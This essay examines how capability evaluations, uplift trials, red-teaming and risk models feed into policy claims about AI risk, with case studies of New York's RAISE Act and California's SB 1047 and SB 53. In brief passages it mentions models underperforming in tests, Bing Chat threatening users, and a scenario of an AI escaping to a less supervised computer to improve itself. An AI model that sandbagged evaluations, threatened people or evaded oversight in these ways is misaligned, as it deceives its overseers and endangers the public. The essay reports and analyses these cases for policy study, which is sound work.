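# How far policy claims about AI risk rest on capability evaluations and published evidence

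## How a test result becomes a policy claim

A policy claim about AI risk is a statement about the dangers of AI made to justify or oppose a law, rule, order or public commitment. Legislators make such claims when they introduce bills, companies when they lobby or publish promises, and campaigners when they want legislators or companies to act. Most recent claims concern general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write, program and answer scientific questions.

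Laws now back some of these claims. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish and follow plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The gravest harms that the act's supporters warn of, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, have not happened, so nobody can count them the way a transport ministry counts road deaths. Researchers test the models instead, and other people use the results to infer what could happen in the world.

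### Four kinds of claim

Arguments about AI law tend to run together four statements that need different evidence:

1. A model has a certain ability.
2. That ability raises the chance of harm.
3. The harm is near.
4. A given rule would reduce it.

All four kinds of claim appear in the campaign for the RAISE Act. The office of the bill's sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, made three of them in a press release of 12 June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025). It made a claim about ability when it wrote that OpenAI's newest model could help experts with the "operational planning" needed to recreate a known biological threat. It also warned that AI "in the wrong hands" poses catastrophic risks, a claim about harm, and that the model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices, a claim about time. The claim about the rule appeared in a headline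 in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), "We Must Pass the RAISE Act to Prevent AI-Generated Bioweapons".

A claim that a model will cause harm needs more evidence than a test of its abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adopts safety standards that define risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Estimating that probability requires knowing who would use the ability, what else they would need (a laboratory, materials, patience) and what they could already do without the model. The risk that a model adds beyond existing tools is its marginal risk, which a test score alone does not reveal. A claim that a rule would reduce the risk needs still more evidence, because a legislator can believe that models will soon help people build weapons and still doubt that making developers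 publish plans will stop anyone.

### The kinds of evidence

A *capability evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do. Researchers give the model a set of tasks, such as answering virology questions or finding security flaws in programs, and score its responses. A test with standard tasks and scoring is called a benchmark. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details that identify a result: the model's version and settings, the tools it could use, its limits on text or queries, the wording of the prompts, the scoring rule and the baseline for comparison. Testers see how the model responds only under those conditions, so any claim about how well it would do on a real job is an inference. Validity is the extent to which a test result supports such an inference.

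In an *uplift trial*, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI model. The difference between the groups' results measures the *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration, so applying the result to next year's model, or to a determined criminal, takes further argument. It also rightly criticises organisations for using the word "uplift" inconsistently. An example appears in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports a "7% uplift from browsing" on a biology test, but this refers to the rise in the model's own score when it could search the web,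 with no human participants involved.

In *red-teaming*, specialists try to make a model produce something harmful. If they succeed, they know the model can do it, but not whether anyone could use the output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with an ordinary web search. It is harder to interpret a test that finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change our estimate of the risk, and finds current benchmarks adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude short for rare, catastrophic ones. For example, if a model gave a catastrophic answer to one prompt in a million, a test of 500 independent prompts would still find nothing 99.95% of the time.

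An *incident record* documents cases in which an AI system failed or someone misused it. It is the best evidence that a kind of harm can happen. But it omits cases that nobody reported, and its compilers usually have to guess whether the person who misused the AI would have succeeded without it.

A *risk model* breaks a harmful scenario into parts and puts numbers on them, such as how many people might try to cause the harm and how often they would succeed. Some of the numbers may come from tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses benchmark scores as indirect evidence because red-teaming and uplift studies cost more and go out of date with each new AI model. It relies on experts to turn the scores into estimates. The analyst therefore observes only the score, and uses assumptions and expert opinion to get from it to the estimated harm. A good risk model at least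 states these so that others can dispute them.

*Forecasts* attach a date or a probability to something that has not happened. A forecaster can observe a past trend but assumes that it will continue. One such trend is the rise in AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The evaluation group METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half, at a 50% success rate.

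*Expert judgement* is what informed people believe, and outsiders who consult them see only the belief. The other kinds of evidence also include expert judgement more often than a reader would guess from their numbers. For example, developers set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take a stated action, and someone has to decide whether a model has reached one. No single score settled this for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the test results and determined that neither model reached the threshold that the company calls "High".

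### From the test to the statute

A test result usually appears first in a system card or research paper, then in a summary by an institute or journalist, then in testimony or public comment, and finally in the text of a bill or order. Some claims skip stages. For example, the sponsor of the RAISE Act took a claim directly from a system card to a press release.

Some of the detail a policymaker would need is missing before anyone else reports a test result, because the testers never produced it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 32.4% included a comparison with human performance, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

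More detail is lost when test results are written up. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and reports that essential details, including what was tested and under which conditions, are often missing or scattered across sources. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting that an outsider would need to rerun the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Most of these results are everyday benchmark scores, so the figures describe general reporting habits better than they describe the reporting of tests for dangerous abilities that reach legislators.

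OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini is much more detailed. It gives 95% confidence intervals and warns that they may be too narrow. It also distinguishes the models on sale from "helpful-only" versions, which OpenAI trains to answer even unsafe requests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category, while the launch candidates consistently refused the operational planning steps.

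The card also shows how much a claim can depend on the comparison group. On one multiple-choice test of hands-on biological knowledge, o3 and o4-mini scored above 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but no higher than 80%, the experts' consensus score. Someone could cite this test to report that o3 beats most experts or, using the consensus score, that it does not beat the experts.

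In its summary of the biology results, OpenAI wrote that the models could help experts plan the reproduction of a known threat, but that "this risk is limited" because such people already know a lot. Several tests indicated that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, and OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Gounardes's press release included the statements that the models could help experts and were on the cusp of helping novices. It left out the names of the models, the remark that the risk was limited, the finding that neither model had reached the High threshold, and every human baseline. The quotations are accurate, and the New York State Senate's print version of the release links to the card, so a reader with enough time could find the missing details. But the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that people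 in policy have limited time to piece together the technical side of a result.

A news summary can change the meaning of a result by leaving out a caveat. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards that go with High capability in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explained that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it was acting as a precaution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI was treating the model this way because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". The word "potentially" keeps some of the doubt, but the sentence omits OpenAI's admission that it lacked definitive evidence, and someone who reads no further may well mistake a precaution for a finding.

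Legislation may omit the evidence behind it entirely. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* goes from its short title directly to the new article of business law, with no statement of findings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, a draft from July 2026, likewise moves from title to definitions. Anyone who wants to know which test persuaded the drafters has to look in press releases and debates. A test can also be part of the rule itself. The law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that the order, signed in June 2026, requires agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for cyber abilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The score then has legal weight, though the public cannot inspect the test.

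Lost detail can understate the danger as well as exaggerate it. OpenAI warns in the o3 system card that its evaluations give a lower bound, since better prompting, more time or further training could bring out abilities that the testers missed. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models sometimes underperform in tests. A summary that drops those caveats makes a model look safer than the testers thought it was.

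### An invented example

This example is invented, including the model and all the numbers. A developer tests a model called M-4 on 200 multiple-choice virology questions, and the result becomes a policy claim in the following steps.

| Stage | Wording | What the writer left out |
|---|---|---|
| System card | "The March test version of M-4, without safety training and with web search, answered 60% of 200 multiple-choice questions correctly (95% interval: 53% to 67%). Specialists without web search averaged 55%." | How the developer chose the questions |
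| Institute's summary | "M-4 answers 60% of expert virology questions, ahead of the experts at 55%." | The version, the web search, the multiple-choice format, the error margin |
| Testimony | "Leading AI models now beat virologists at their own subject." | The model's name, both scores, the fact that this was one test |
| Memo in support of a bill | "AI can now do an expert's work." | Virology, and any sign that a test took place |

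The test does not support the memo's claim, even though each writer stayed fairly close to the sentence before and nobody lied. The specialists' 55% falls inside the model's error margin, so M-4 may not have beaten them, and it had a search engine while they did not. Answering set questions also differs from a virologist's work, much of which is deciding what to try, running the experiment and noticing that it has gone wrong. The test does support something like "on these questions, M-4 with web search scored about as well as specialists without it", which is a real finding and possibly a worrying one.

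Nobody in the story has run an uplift trial, but if AI can do an expert's work, it seems to the memo's reader that anyone with a subscription has an expert at hand and that harm has become more likely. An opponent of the bill can misuse the same result just as easily by saying that M-4 poses no threat because it got 40% of the questions wrong, even though the specialists got 45% wrong.

Better reporting would prevent some of this, but it would not settle how much evidence a government needs before it acts. Officials may have to choose between acting on thin evidence and letting the risk grow while they wait for more, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". One answer is for governments to hold off on new rules until someone has demonstrated a risk beyond what existing tools already allow. Another is for lawmakers to begin with rules that make developers produce and disclose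 the missing evidence. A third is for governments and developers to agree in advance which test results will oblige them to act, and how.

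## The view that regulation should wait for demonstrated risk

In the summer of 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Some of its best-known opponents favoured regulating AI but thought this bill went further than the evidence supported. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She supported rules against "demonstrable risks to public safety" but wrote that SB 1047 was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and nonconsensual deepfakes, which were already harming people.

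Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), argued in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that policymakers should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Until then, in his view, the laws that already cover every computer system should cover AI too. His firm invests in technology companies, so it has a financial stake in how AI is regulated.

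### The case for waiting

Anyone can think of another way to misuse a general-purpose model, and no finite set of tests can rule out every misuse, so a duty to prevent speculative harms has no obvious stopping point. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, a group of organisations objected that one clause would require developers "to guarantee that their models cannot be misused", a promise that even a hammer manufacturer could hardly make about its product. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) criticised the bill for regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. A legislature can count the victims of misuse before and after it passes a law.

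Supporters of this view consider the harms of regulation certain. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the bill made the original developer liable for what others did with them. The bill also required a way to shut a model down, and she doubted that any entrepreneur would build a product on a model whose developer could "pull the plug at any time". a16z (2024), in its own letter to Wiener, predicted that the bill would reduce innovation and investment and weaken the United States' position. Casado also counted lost benefits as a harm, citing self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

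"Certain" is too strong a word for these costs, though. Lofgren's main example of a company holding back was Meta's decision not to release some models in Europe, and the rest of her case about costs was a forecast. a16z's *The Evidence Gap* itself describes a shortage of evidence for courts that have to weigh the burdens of state AI laws against their benefits. It does seem right that compliance costs start when a law takes effect and fall on firms that can report them, whereas nobody can point to the catastrophe that a law prevented.

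The remaining argument is that a claim nobody can test is a claim nobody can correct. A warning with no date and no test survives every uneventful year, and a law that rests on it never comes up for repeal. Marc Andreessen, Casado's colleague and a founder of the firm, made a version of this argument on Lex Fridman's podcast. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break interviews from the podcast into premises and conclusions. In a 2026 revision they reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

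1. Arguments that AI will destroy humanity contain no testable hypothesis or predictive model, and nothing could prove them false.
2. Claims of that kind are religious speculation, not science.
3. Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof, and the destruction of humanity is an extraordinary claim.
4. The arguments also contradict themselves, because they imagine an AI able to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following would derail it.
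5. They are therefore unfounded speculation.

The chain is in the models' words rather than Andreessen's, although two doctoral students who checked 200 such chains accepted 196 without reservation. It concerns extinction and contains nothing about regulation, so a reader who wants a policy conclusion has to add the premise that governments should not legislate on claims of this sort.

Premise 4 is the weakest, because a very capable system can still blindly follow an instruction that its designers worded badly. Whether Premise 1 holds depends on which claim is at issue. Truong and colleagues compare Andreessen with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky described how an AI could find security flaws, reach the internet, move to a less supervised computer and improve itself there. Researchers can test whether a model finds security flaws, but they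 cannot safely test the last steps, so Andreessen's objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's conclusion than against the early steps.

Lofgren wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" and that developers did not yet have the standardised evaluations they would need to tell whether a model could cause the harms in the bill. Further research could resolve her objection, unlike the objection that the claim is untestable in principle.

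### What the governor asked for

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed at most partly with opponents of early regulation, who often count him as an ally. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and accepted that California might have to act alone. He would not, however, accept a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means a study of how fast models are improving and where that leads. Such a study could justify a law before anyone had been harmed.

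Newsom also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". That may be true, but he cited no evidence for it, even though he wanted the bill's supporters to substantiate the same kind of claim about future danger. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he promised to work on the missing analysis with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. A year later he signed a different law, SB 53.

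Wiener rejected any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis. In a statement from California Senate District 11, he pointed to the "leading AI minds" who had helped to write it and to AI companies' own acknowledgement that the risks were real and growing. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, had likewise told the governor they were deeply concerned about "the next generation of AI". These are legitimate expert judgements, but they do not provide the tests Lofgren was asking for.

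### Marginal risk, step by step

Casado wrote that leading academics had already proposed a focus on marginal risk. The fullest account comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They deal with deliberate misuse of open models, and their baseline is either closed models or older technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their analysis. Fraudulent email serves here as an illustration:

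1. **Threat.** The analyst says who would do what to whom: criminals use an open model to write emails that trick bank customers into giving up their passwords.
2. **Existing risk.** How much of this fraud happens without open models?
3. **Existing defences.** Spam filters stop many of the emails, and banks block some of the payments.
4. **Added risk.** The analyst looks for evidence that open models would increase the fraud that gets through, compared with what criminals can do already.
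5. **Ease of defence.** Perhaps the filters can adapt within weeks, or perhaps banks would have to replace passwords altogether.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The analyst states them, for example that criminals will not write better emails by hand.

The steps lead only to an estimate. As *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) points out, the framework does not set exact criteria for the assessment, and two people who agree on every step can still disagree about whether the added risk justifies a law.

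Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and scams, and found that most had not clearly assessed marginal risk. In a summary for Stanford HAI, a research institute, they called an MIT study a "cautionary tale" about omitting a comparison with closed models or web search. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, such as the automated search for software flaws, but found the research overall "insufficient" to characterise it. They asked for more research and expected the risk to change as models and defences changed.

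None of this makes them opponents of regulation. In an earlier policy brief, *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) warned that licensing and liability for downstream harm would fall hardest on open developers. They also wrote that some interventions work better at "choke points" further along the path to harm, and both points are mostly advice about where to regulate.

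Kapoor and colleagues' finding changed as others used it. Lofgren cited the paper for the statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. But the paper dealt only with open models, and a shortage of good studies does not show that the danger is small. Casado redefined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy, as computer worms did in the early days of the internet. If a model doubled the success rate of an ordinary scam, Kapoor and colleagues would count that as a large marginal risk, but it might not meet Casado's definition at all, because scams are not new.

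### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 1,000 attempts at a certain attack succeed with a search engine and 50 of every 1,000 succeed with an AI model.

When the success rate of attacks rises from 4% to 5%, the absolute increase is 1 percentage point and the relative increase is 25%. A campaigner for a new law can therefore accurately write "AI makes attacks 25% more likely to succeed", and a lobbyist against it can just as accurately write "AI adds one success per hundred attempts".

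Neither is much use to a legislator who does not know how many people will try and how much damage each success does. If the attack is a scam that costs its victim $200, ten more successes cost $2,000. If each success kills a thousand people, ten more kill 10,000. With ten attempts a year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.4 to 0.5 a year, or one more each decade, which would still be intolerable for an attack that kills thousands. More people may also try because of the model. If attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and the success rate rises by the same one point, successes rise from 40 to 75, or by 88%.

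### What would count as a demonstration

Even this simple difference would be very hard to demonstrate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 5% at the usual 5% significance level, a randomised trial would need about 6,700 people in each group, none of whom could be allowed to carry out a real attack. A government that insists on that standard will miss small increases in the chance that an attempt succeeds, even when a single success would do enormous harm. This is the most serious difficulty for the view, because the harms in SB 1047 were of that kind.

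Defenders of this view have answers of varying quality. Casado names no test or level of risk that would satisfy him, and his precedent is the computer worm, which policymakers dealt with after it had appeared. He relies instead on past warnings that proved wrong. He writes that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far stronger models had since been in use for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape", and that deepfakes had not swung the 2024 election. These are fair criticisms of the people who made those predictions. But he chose two warnings out of many and was writing about the models of 2024, so his examples cannot establish what later models can do.

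Lofgren and her colleague Anna Eshoo (2024) had a better answer for weapons, proposing in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly federal controls on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such controls help whether or not a model adds to the risk, so nobody has to measure its contribution first. They also argued that SB 1047 would do little to stop weapon-makers, who could still download models released in other states. Physical controls would do less against cyberattacks, which need no laboratory or rare material.

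Lofgren and Eshoo treated waiting for evidence as compatible with making companies disclose some of it. Lofgren's August letter cites the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had advised the government to monitor open models for emerging risks but not to restrict them yet. Monitoring requires information from developers, and Lofgren and Eshoo supported the bill's public reporting requirements and whistleblower protections.

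### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk also depends on the date of the baseline. Suppose the model in the worked example spreads until every attacker has it. The next model raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, and three more add a point each. Each release adds only one point to what was already available, and the relative increase shrinks from 25% for the first model to 12.5% for the fifth. Yet attackers now succeed 9% of the time, more than twice as often as they did with a search engine. If regulators approve each release because it adds little risk, they can allow the whole increase without ever considering whether it is acceptable.

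Kapoor and colleagues partly allow for this, because an analyst must also look at defences and can repeat the exercise when either side improves. Better filters might bring the rate back to 4%. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist whose arguments Truong and colleagues also reconstruct, is more confident. He expects AI to improve gradually, which would give engineers time to add guardrails as they did with jet engines. He also expects countermeasures to follow new threats, as they have before.

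This argument is persuasive for scams, because defenders see thousands of attempts and learn from them. It is much less persuasive for a harm that gives defenders no second chance, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies to LeCun in the same comparison. Open models add a further problem because developers cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, as Kapoor and colleagues note. A government that waits too long can therefore restrict the next model but cannot bring the baseline back down. Reporting two comparisons would help. A comparison with the tools available today would show what blocking a release would achieve, and a comparison with a fixed year before the models spread would show how much the total risk has changed.

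### The position since the veto

Andreessen Horowitz has not changed its position. In *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), the firm's partners welcomed Washington's shift from "pause AI" to "win the AI race" and discussed why people had wrongly compared open models to nuclear weapons. The firm's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* accepts that Congress may need to fill gaps in existing law, but says that any new law on AI harms "should focus on marginal risk".

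The wider debate may have become slightly more pessimistic. In their 2026 revision, Truong and colleagues found that later podcast episodes were slightly more likely to contain pessimistic conclusions about AI. The guests differ between episodes, so this does not mean that anyone changed their mind. Speakers from industry were less likely to be pessimistic than others.

An actual attack carried out with an AI model's help would not necessarily change this view. Someone who reasons as Kapoor and colleagues do would first ask whether the attacker could have succeeded with older tools. Under Casado's stricter definition, a faster or cheaper version of a familiar attack is not a new class of risk, however many victims it has.

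## The view that law should produce the missing evidence

A government that waits for evidence of AI risk depends on someone collecting it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that some risks go unstudied, partly because developers have little reason to look for dangers or to report the ones they find. They agree with Lofgren and Casado that the evidence is thin, but conclude that the first laws on AI should require people to gather more of it.

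### Why the evidence is thin

Developers learn things about their models that outsiders cannot, and they choose what to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Nobody came to harm, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong, so outside researchers could not learn from the incident.

Some risks are also easier to measure than others. Developers can easily find a model's openly hostile statements about a group of people and train it not to make them, but subtler bias in the words it associates with that group remains after the training. There is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch, and Casper and colleagues write that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings.

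They also complain that AI companies supply much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. That gives the companies influence over the evidence, but it is less clear that this makes the evidence too reassuring. For example, the warning that Gounardes quoted in support of the RAISE Act came from OpenAI's own system card.

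### Fifteen goals

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule imposes little burden if the risk turns out to be small and produces information either way. For example, if a law makes developers register every model above a certain cost and legislators set the threshold badly, some companies will fill in forms unnecessarily.

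They list 15 goals for rules of this kind, beginning with a government institute that studies risks and tests models. Nine more concern documents. Developers would register their models, describe what each is for, assess its risks, let outsiders assess them too, and publish plans for reducing them. They would also report on how people use the models after release and record their security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. Two goals concern how the documents are used. Regulators and (with redactions) the public could read them, and courts could compare one developer's documents with another's. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents.

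Developers would have to register even models they never release, so a government would at least know these models exist. The outside assessors would have to state what access they had, which methods they used and what they found, details that published test results often lack. Under the most unusual proposal, courts would compare developers with one another. If four developers had tested for a certain danger and a fifth had not, a judge could hold the omission against the fifth.

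Casper and colleagues have a good argument for making investigation and reporting compulsory. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, since an opposing lawyer may later show the document to a jury. When reporting is voluntary, a company that investigates a danger takes on a legal risk that a competitor avoids by not investigating. A duty to investigate removes that advantage.

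They are less convincing about the downsides. They call the harm from unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" without giving a figure, and point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do the most burdensome items, which is little evidence about the burden on the next company to enter the market. They answer the worry that reports will lead to stricter laws by saying this would happen only if the information persuaded legislators, which seems fair.

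By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of the 15 goals as of February 2025. The United States had met one, by having a government AI institute.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues also suspect that some calls for more evidence are a way of stalling. They print three statements that the evidence does not yet justify acting, with the subject blanked out, and invite the reader to guess the speakers. The speakers are a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer arguing against climate action in 1990, and Lofgren and her colleagues on SB 1047.

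The resemblance proves little, because an honest request for evidence sounds the same as a dishonest one. Lofgren supported public reporting by developers, whereas tobacco companies lobbied against strong warnings on cigarette packets. The examples also come from disputes in which the danger was real, while Casado chose his from warnings that turned out to be wrong, so neither set shows how often early warnings are right.

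*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes what tobacco and oil companies knew about the harms of their products. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Researchers at ExxonMobil later modelled future warming with an accuracy of 63% to 83%, but the company continued to tell the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have published safety frameworks.

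The larger difference is in what the companies know. A court could have learned the truth about smoking by ordering tobacco firms to open their files. OpenAI's files could not have settled how dangerous ChatGPT agent was, because the company itself lacked definitive evidence and someone would have had to run a study to get it. The tobacco comparison therefore supports the goals that reveal what companies already know, such as incident reports and whistleblower protection. The case for compulsory risk assessments does not depend on that comparison or on anyone having lied.

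### The evidence dilemma and California's answer

Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report at Newsom's request after he vetoed SB 1047. They adopt the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, which warned that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", but that a sudden leap in AI abilities while policymakers wait for more evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

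Rules that generate evidence ease this dilemma, because a legislature loses less by adopting them too early and has better information for its next decision. They do not remove it, because AI abilities could jump before the reports come in, and someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough for a stricter rule.

Newsom had asked for an empirical analysis, and Bommasani and colleagues interpreted "empirical" broadly, counting as evidence observed harms, comparisons with historical cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing such as red-teaming. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They also argue that AI testing lacks the mature science that allows medicine to insist on randomised trials.

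That example is somewhat easier than the AI case, because physicists can predict an explosion from a well-tested theory. Climate models rest on physics too. No comparable theory connects how a developer trains a model to the harm people may later do with it, so a simulated AI disaster deserves less weight than a simulated heatwave.

Proponents' best historical example is probably the internet. In 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had pointed out the underlying weaknesses years earlier, but policymakers dealt with incidents one at a time, and the flaws remained when the network became commercial. The example shows that early design mistakes can be hard to undo, but not which features of today's AI are such mistakes.

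In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues partly agree with the advocates of waiting, advising policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's lead writers, and sixteen others had argued that governments should hold risks to a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues objected that the research milestones in that article were too vague for anyone to tell when they had been met. The California Report is more specific about how to obtain the evidence, recommending public disclosure, access for outside researchers and a system for reporting harm.

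Evidence has to be usable as well as credible. A sound study may find that a model answers virology questions well and still leave a legislator unsure whether to regulate the model or the companies that sell biological materials. A study of which step stops most would-be attackers would be more useful. Health officials have an established system, GRADE, for rating how far to trust a body of research, and AI policy has nothing comparable.

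### What California and New York require

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law's opening findings, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite the California Report and copy part of one of its principles almost word for word. The legislature described the danger cautiously, finding that "there is concern" that advanced AI could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. That finding would be true even if the concern proved groundless.

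The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a statement of findings, which includes the same phrase about concern. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The two laws are now very similar.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
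|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations; most duties fall on "large" ones, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What large developers publish | A safety framework, and with each new model a summary of its risk assessments and their results | The same, with the framework described "in detail" |
| What large developers report in confidence | Summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule |
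| Who receives the reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
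| Yearly public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Both laws forbid developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable under the circumstances. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clauses mention only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the rule faces no stated fine. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, but it does not restrict how legislators, investors or campaigners describe the same test result.

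The public sees less than the list of duties suggests. Incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from both states' public records laws. Developers may black out trade secrets and security details in what they publish if they explain why and keep the full text for five years. A developer can use its usual system card to meet the duty to report on a new model.

The laws also contain a version of the marginal-risk test. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can get it in a substantially similar form elsewhere. If a library book explains how to make a poison, a developer could therefore argue that a model that gives much the same explanation poses no catastrophic risk legally.

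Earlier versions of SB 53 were stronger. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a version that required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the enacted law does not. A later analysis from the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exemption and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticised the protections as too narrow. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

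New York took the same approach. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the original maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state kept some stricter terms, including a rule that large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay towards the regulator's costs to operate a frontier model there. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

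### The European code

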